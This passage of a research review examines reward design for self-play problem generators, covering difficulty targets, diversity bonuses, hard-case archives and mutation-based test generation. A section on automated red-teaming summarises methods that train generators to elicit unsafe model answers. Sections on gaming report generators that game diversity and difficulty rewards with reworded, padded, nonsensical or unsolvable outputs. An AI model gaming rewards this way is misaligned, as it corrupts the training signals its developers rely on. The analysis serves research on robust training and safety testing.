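A designer can instead choose in advance the desired share tᵢ of puzzles at each difficulty level *i*, and give each puzzle at that level a reward of log(tᵢ/πᵢ), where πᵢ is the generator's current share. A puzzle gets a reward of 0.69 if its level is at half the desired share, and −0.69 if its level is at twice the desired share. The average reward is minus the KL divergence between the current and desired distributions, so it is highest when they match. Inverse probability scaling with tᵢ in place of the reward leads to the same result and has the same problem with small groups.

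Here is how the methods compare on the five-level example, with equal shares at the start and no errors in measuring frequency or difficulty.

| Method | Each extreme | Each neighbor | Middle level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizing p(1 − p) | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Flat reward from 0.25 to 0.75 | 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| MARA, τ = 0.18, β = 0.02 | 0.001% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Proportional to p(1 − p) | 6.6% | 26.0% | 34.7% |
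| Proportional to p(1 − p) + 0.1 | 12.1% | 23.6% | 28.7% |
| MARA, τ = 0.04 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Uniform targets or a uniform histogram | 20% | 20% | 20% |

*Optimizing Coverage and Difficulty in Reinforcement Learning for Quiz Composition* (2026) uses a histogram reward for whole quizzes. An agent starts from a random quiz and changes it in steps. Each step earns a positive reward if it brings the quiz closer to the desired mix of topics and difficulty, and a negative one if it takes the quiz further away. Because the reward applies to the whole set, easy questions are worth including whenever the quiz has too few of them. A generator that writes puzzles one at a time would get a less precise signal from this reward, since one score for a batch doesn't show which puzzles improved it.

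The mix of difficulties can also be set after generation. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* trains its solver on stored problems, with weights of 0.2 for easy, 0.3 for medium and 0.5 for hard. "Easy" means seven successes in eight attempts and "hard" means one or two, and the system discards problems that the solver always or never gets right. The weights control how often the solver practices on each difficulty, but they can't supply problems that the generator doesn't write. If only 50 of 1,000 stored problems were hard and half of the draws had to be hard, the solver would see those 50 repeatedly.

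A generator could match the target difficulty histogram and still use the tunnel-vision strategy, by filling every difficulty level with multiplications of different lengths. The setter-solver method's coverage loss discourages this by rewarding variety among goals of the same difficulty.

### Invalid cases that pass as hard ones

Rewarding very hard cases also encourages the generator to produce broken ones. Suppose it writes equal numbers of unsolvable puzzles and valid puzzles with a pass rate of 0.02. If a solver attempts each puzzle eight times, it will fail every attempt on about 85% of the valid ones, so about 54% of the puzzles it never solves are unsolvable. The solver would need 149 attempts to have a 95% chance of solving a valid puzzle at least once. In practice, the share of unsolvable puzzles can be much higher, as it was in Allen and Stäblein's Countdown project.

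The setter's validity loss helps only in part, because it trains the setter on goals the solver has already reached and doesn't support valid goals that are still beyond the solver. A few failures at such a goal are also hardly enough for the judge to learn whether its pass rate is 0.01 or zero.

*CoDiQ* (2026) trains a model to make questions harder over several rounds and includes validity in the reward. A question earns zero if it is judged unsolvable, repetitive or easier than the previous version. Otherwise, a harder question earns between 0.74 and 1, depending partly on the estimated confidence that it has a solution. The formula treats any confidence below 0.5 as 0.5, so low confidence reduces a harder question's reward by at most 0.1 unless the validity check rejects the question. A harder but unsolvable question that passes the check therefore earns more than a valid question of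 unchanged difficulty, which earns at most 0.6.

A minimum reward for hard cases is much safer if an independent check shows that each case can be solved. A brute-force search can confirm that a Countdown puzzle has a solution, and a tester can require that another driving system avoid the crash. For open-ended mathematics problems without an answer key, a designer could give the minimum reward only after a stronger model has found a solution that a checker can confirm. This would also exclude any problem too hard for the stronger model.

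Very easy cases need less protection against invalid puzzles, because a correct answer already proves that the puzzle is solvable. A designer without a reliable validity check could therefore restore the reward for easy cases first, and reward hard cases only when the solver still occasionally solves them.

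## Do diversity bonuses keep rare extreme cases?

Most diversity bonuses bring back lost topics but not the very easy and very hard cases, because they don't measure how cases differ in difficulty. An archive can keep some of the extremes by storing the hardest valid case of each type, and a reward for exposing new faults can keep some by making a rare case worth as much as a common one.

### What each bonus compares

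A diversity bonus requires a measure of similarity and a record of earlier cases. Designers of language-model generators usually compare problems by wording, embeddings or required skill. Testers are more likely to compare outcomes. *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2024) compares how a trained agent behaves in each test, and *MIST-RL* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares which faults in a program each test exposes.

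| Method | What it compares | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| R-Zero | Wording | Current batch |
| *OpenSIR* | Embedding of the problem | All earlier problems |
| Prism (Mishra) | Topic cluster | Whole run, with old counts fading |
| R-Diverse (Li and colleagues) | Code that solves the problem | Current batch and earlier rounds |
| Betten and colleagues | Behavior of a set of agents | Whole run |
| Mazouni and colleagues | Behavior of the tested agent | Whole run |
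| MIST-RL (Zhu and colleagues) | Faults exposed | Current test suite |

A bonus that depends only on topic leaves the mix of difficulties within each topic unchanged. If two puzzles on the same topic receive the same bonus, the gap between their rewards stays the same, and so does the ratio of their probabilities at the optimum under a KL penalty. In the five-level example with β = 0.02, a generator that covered a hundred topics equally would still write each extreme level only 0.004% of the time. Covering more topics can change the overall mix a little, because some topics are harder than others. A bonus can directly widen the range of difficulties only if it compares puzzles partly by difficulty, as density-aware scaling does when it uses the pass rate as a coordinate.

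### The repetition that R-Zero's penalty missed

R-Zero groups the questions in each batch by BLEU similarity and penalizes each question by its group's share of the batch. In a batch of 128, a question in a group of 32 gets a penalty of 0.25, and a question unlike all the others gets a penalty of 1/128. But a generator could write the same 128 dissimilar questions in every batch and still get the lowest possible penalty.

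Something like this happened in R-Zero, where the penalty fell while repetition rose within and between rounds. Li and colleagues also had GPT-4o compare each new question with its three nearest neighbors from earlier rounds. The share it judged to be duplicates rose from 71% to 84%. The instructions counted two problems as duplicates if both needed the same core method, such as the quadratic formula, so not all of these are literal copies. Some increase is likely even if the generator doesn't change, because each round adds earlier questions that a new one might match.

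R-Diverse adds a memory bank of questions from earlier rounds. If *s* is the share of the solver's answers that agree, the generator's reward is

min(s, 1 − s) − P_batch − P_memory

where P_batch is a repetition penalty within the batch and

P_memory = ½ · max(0, c_max − 0.5) + ½ · max(0, c_mean − 0.25)

c_max is the new question's similarity to its closest match in the bank, and c_mean is its average similarity to the whole bank. The first term penalizes near-copies, and the second penalizes questions that resemble many stored questions, even if they don't closely match any of them.

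To compare skills instead of wording, R-Diverse has a coding model translate each question into a short Python function that solves it, with generic variable names and the question's numbers as inputs. A second model turns the code into an embedding, and the similarity of two questions is the cosine similarity of their embeddings. A puzzle about counting chickens and rabbits from their heads and legs therefore closely matches one about counting cars and motorcycles from their wheels.

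With R-Diverse, the share of duplicates fell from 59% to 53%, even though the bank grew. The table shows average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks.

| Base model and method | Before training | After 3 rounds | After 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters, R-Zero | 42.6% | 49.1% | 42.9% |
| 4 billion, R-Diverse | 42.6% | 50.7% | 52.6% |
| 8 billion, R-Zero | 49.2% | 54.7% | 53.1% |
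| 8 billion, R-Diverse | 49.2% | 55.4% | 56.5% |

The main benefit of R-Diverse is that it avoids R-Zero's decline after round three, which erased nearly all of the smaller model's gains. R-Diverse's further improvement is less certain. More than half of the smaller model's improvement comes from two AIME competition tests of 30 questions each, and its score on one of them had earlier dropped from 11.7% to 2.2% in a single round.

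Either of R-Diverse's two changes alone seems to prevent most of the decline. The smaller model scored 49.6% without the memory component and 50.5% without the code comparison. But repetition may not be the only cause, since R-Zero's labels also became less accurate from round to round.

R-Diverse does little to keep very easy and very hard questions. A new question on which 95% of the solver's answers agree gets a reward of 0.05 before penalties. If other penalties are negligible, an exact copy of a stored question with 50% agreement can get 0.5 minus a copying penalty of 0.25, which leaves 0.25, or five times as much. The bank also stores only questions with agreement of about 30% to 80%, so the stored questions that R-Diverse later mixes into the solver's training don't include very easy or very hard ones.

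The questions' average pass rate supports this: it stayed between 47% and 51% in all five rounds for the solver that the generator was targeting. The average doesn't measure their spread, but it gives no sign that the bonus moved the generator away from medium difficulty.

### Topic bonuses in Prism and OpenSIR

Before training, Prism sorts a reference set of about 12,500 mathematics problems into 128 clusters by their embeddings. It then counts how many generated problems fall into each cluster, with older counts fading by 1% per batch. The counts carry over between rounds. The reward is

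difficulty score × (1 + 5 · exp(−n/n̄))

where n is the count for the problem's cluster and n̄ is the average count. The second factor is 6 for an unvisited cluster, 2.8 for one with an average count, and 1.25 for one with three times the average.

The difficulty score is zero outside pass rates of 0.5 to 0.9, so an extreme problem earns no reward even if its topic is rare. Multiplying by the bonus also widens the reward gaps between difficulty levels within a topic. In the five-level example with β = 0.1, applying the 2.8 multiplier to the variance reward would cut each extreme level's share of the topic from 5.7% to 0.24%. Such a bonus can therefore narrow the range of difficulty while broadening the range of topics.

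Prism broadens the range of topics. The untrained model's questions covered 89 of the 128 clusters, R-Zero's covered 65 and Prism's covered 107. Nearly 40% of R-Zero's questions were in a single cluster, almost all of them near-identical questions about dividing polynomials. But Mishra measured coverage with the same embeddings and clusters that the reward used, so the improvement partly shows that the generator learned to earn its reward. Measuring coverage with a different embedding model would be a better test.

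Prism's solver beat R-Zero's by one to four points on each of seven benchmarks. Mishra describes the R-Zero baseline as a new run under identical conditions, but five of its seven scores match those in Li and colleagues' paper to two decimal places, so they may be previously published figures. In a separate test on 500 problems, the topic bonus alone raised accuracy by 0.9 points, less than the standard error of about 1.8.

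OpenSIR starts from one problem, "What is 1+1?", and adds every valid new problem to a pool. Its diversity score is the distance from a new problem's embedding to the nearest one in the pool. Without this score, the number of different concepts in the generated problems fell from 5,914 to 3,328. The solver's average accuracy also fell, from 29.6% to 26.8% on mathematics and from 17.0% to 14.5% on general reasoning. The generator must name up to three concepts for each problem. If the count relies on those names, some of the drop in concepts could come from differences in how often the generator called the same concept by different names.

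OpenSIR adds its diversity score to the difficulty score instead of multiplying them. A problem that the solver always gets right receives no points for difficulty but keeps its points for diversity, so some easy problems could remain. They are still unlikely to reach the solver, because OpenSIR trains it on the problems with the highest total scores.

### Archives of hard cases

An archive preserves rare cases more directly, by dividing possible cases into types, called niches, and storing the best case found so far in each. The generator needs to produce a rare case only once for the archive to store it. If a generator writes a certain hard puzzle once in 27,000 tries on average, as in the five-level example at β = 0.02, a designer needs about 81,000 tries for a 95% chance of capturing it.

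Betten and colleagues tested an archive on four small versions of Atari games. Each case is a game situation, and an agent fails it if its game ends within ten steps. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Fifteen trained agents play from the same situation.
2. The situation goes into a cell of a two-dimensional grid. One axis measures how much the agents' games differ, and the other measures how confident the agents are at the start.
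3. If at least one agent passes, and a larger share fails than for the cell's current occupant, the new situation replaces it.

In one version, a genetic algorithm makes new situations by altering ones already in the archive, so each hard case becomes a starting point for finding others. In another, the archive only filters failures that MDPFuzz found with a single agent. On the submarine game Seaquest, 20 new agents failed 92% of the cases from the first version and 61% of those from the second. The two versions differ in other ways, but this suggests that an archive works better as part of the search than as a filter afterward.

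Betten and colleagues also compared the archive with a list of the 2,500 hardest cases. Cases from the archive led to over 40% more distinct game states in two games and about 13 times as many in Space Invaders. In Breakout the list did slightly better, perhaps because the two axes don't capture what varies in that game. In Asterix, one agent accounted for 91% of passes on the list's cases, so the list mostly repeated situations that this agent could handle and the others couldn't.

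This archive keeps only the hard end of the difficulty range, because harder cases replace easier ones. It also rejects any case that every agent fails, treating it as unsolvable, so with 15 agents the hardest case it can store is one that 14 of them fail. If each agent independently had a 2% chance of passing a valid case, the archive would reject that case 74% of the time. A designer who wants both ends could make difficulty one of the archive's axes, with separate cells for cases that few, some or most agents fail.

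Mazouni and colleagues tested single agents with two search methods that compare behavior. MAP-Elites keeps the case in each cell on which the agent earned the lowest total reward. Novelty Search looks only for new behavior, regardless of the agent's performance. On a moon-landing task, MAP-Elites found about three times as many faults as random testing with the same 5,000 tests, in nearly three times as many cells. It found 30% more faults on a walking task and 12% more on a taxi task, but with no clear increase in the variety of faulty behavior. Novelty Search did better than MAP-Elites on the walking task but found 23% fewer faults than random testing on the taxi task, and its results varied more between runs.

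The choice of axes strongly affects what counts as variety. On the landing task, the axes were the craft's first point of contact with the ground and its vertical speed. The archive collected failures with many different first contact points, but the craft's final positions were up to 30% closer together than under random testing. Mazouni and colleagues suggest that the craft often touched down in different places and then hit the same edge of the terrain. If so, many of the archive's cells may have contained the same fault.

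### Rewards for new faults

MIST-RL trains a language model to write tests for short programs, and rewards a test only if it exposes a fault that no earlier test in the same suite exposed. A separate tool makes copies of each program, called mutants, each with one small deliberate fault, such as < changed to <=. A test kills a mutant if it gives a different result on the mutant than on the original program.

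Suppose a program has mutants A, B and C. If the first test kills A and B, it earns a reward for both. A second test that kills only B is penalized, and a third that kills C earns a reward. The penalty for a redundant test grows exponentially with its position in the suite, so the model learns to stop when it can't kill any more mutants. A test that fails on the correct program gets a large penalty and ends the suite.

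This reward favors rare cases in a way that a difficulty reward can't. Once a test has exposed a common fault, further tests earn nothing for exposing it, but the first test to expose a rare fault still earns the full reward for it. Easy tests can also survive. In one program that checks whether rotating a list would sort it, a mutant skipped rotations by one position. MIST-RL found the fault with the list [2, 1]. The comparison model, CodeRM-8B, missed it with longer tests that needed either no rotation or a rotation by two.

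On the HumanEval+ benchmark, MIST-RL's tests killed 74.0% of mutants, compared with 45.5% for CodeRM-8B, the model it was trained from. It also used 6.1 tests per program instead of 7.6. Without the rule that only new faults count, the kill rate was 65.1%. Rewarding new faults therefore added about nine points, and other parts of the training produced the remaining two thirds or so of the improvement. Without the penalty for redundant tests, the model killed about as many mutants but wrote 14.2 tests per program.

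The method needs a list of faults to check against. For a short program, a tool can make that list in advance, but nobody has a complete list of the ways a driving system can fail. A tester could instead reward each new type of failure as it appears, but would again have to choose the types.

### Red-teaming language models

In automated red-teaming, a generator writes prompts meant to make a language model answer unsafely, so that developers can find and fix its weaknesses. If the generator earns 1 for each success, a prompt that works half the time earns 0.5 on average, while one that works 1% of the time earns 0.01. The rarer weakness might matter just as much to the developers, but the generator would need a novelty bonus of at least 0.49 to favor it equally.

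*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) trained such a generator with a KL penalty, and later researchers credit it with showing that changing the penalty's strength can increase diversity. *DiveR-CT* (2024) notes that early methods of this kind often produced less varied and nearly deterministic output. *Explore, Establish, Exploit* (2023) used a bonus for variety within each batch. Without this bonus, the generator collapsed onto a very narrow set of prompts in both experiments.

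*Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) compares several ways to make generated prompts more varied. No strength of KL penalty produced prompts that were both varied and effective. A higher sampling temperature, which makes word choice more random, increased variety, but much less than novelty rewards did. An entropy bonus slightly increased variety of meaning but had no effect on Self-BLEU, which measures overlap in wording. A reward for low Self-BLEU improved both measures, so a bonus for new wording can sometimes broaden meaning as well.

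More recent experiments confirm that narrowing still occurs when the reward counts only success. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) trained three generators with a weak KL penalty of 0.005 while the tested model also learned. After 24 updates, the average embedding distance between prompts with the same aim had fallen to 61% to 63% of its original value, and success rates had risen by 58 to 81 percentage points. In two of the runs, diversity first rose to 141% and 166% of its starting level, so an early measurement would have been misleading.

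A follow-up by Tava (2026), *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, compared a tested model that kept learning with one that stayed fixed. After 12 updates, the generator retained 89% of its original diversity against the learning model and 50% against the fixed one. Each condition was run only once, but the direction of the difference is plausible, because a fixed model lets the generator keep using whatever worked before. Successful prompts were less varied than the full set from the first update onward, so training on success should narrow the output even if nothing else does.

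*Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) tested a diversity term in two settings. In one, it slightly lowered success on the kinds of task used in training but raised success on other tasks, and successful prompts were more varied than those of an untrained model. In the other, it made training collapse completely, and the researchers could not explain why. None of these studies measured whether prompts that expose rare weaknesses survived, rather than just prompts that differ from one another.

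### Gaming and invalid cases

A generator can often earn a diversity bonus without producing useful variety. *PIPETTE* (2026) finds that red-teaming generators can earn diversity bonuses by rewording a few strategies, while their coverage of unfamiliar strategies stops growing. Comparing solution code, as R-Diverse does, makes rewording less effective, but a generator could still earn the bonus by adding pointless steps, such as sorting a list before adding it up, which a puzzle from Wolf and colleagues' generator does.

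Nonsense can also look novel, because it may be unlike anything the generator has written before. Red-teaming researchers have therefore added a penalty for gibberish alongside the entropy bonus. Zhu and colleagues built a similar safeguard into MIST-RL by capping the part of the reward that depends on the quality of each test's checks, so that the model couldn't keep raising its reward by adding checks.

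Too large a diversity bonus can lower quality even when the generator doesn't exploit it. In Prism, accuracy on the 500-problem test was 81.0% with a bonus weight of 5 and 78.8% with a weight of 8. Mishra thinks the stronger bonus made the generator favor obscure topics over good problems, though a difference this small could be chance.

OpenSIR gives the clearest measurement of how validity falls as problems get harder. Its difficulty score is zero when fewer than half of the solver's answers agree. When the researchers lowered that threshold from 0.5 to 0.1, GPT-5's success rate fell from 90% to 78%, so the problems did become harder. But the share of valid problems fell from 70.8% to 42.3%, and the solver's average accuracy on mathematics fell from 29.6% to 26.0%. A problem counted as valid if GPT-5's most common answer matched the solver's, so the invalid ones include sound problems that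 the solver usually got wrong. These affect training in much the same way as unsound problems, because the solver learns from a wrong answer in either case.
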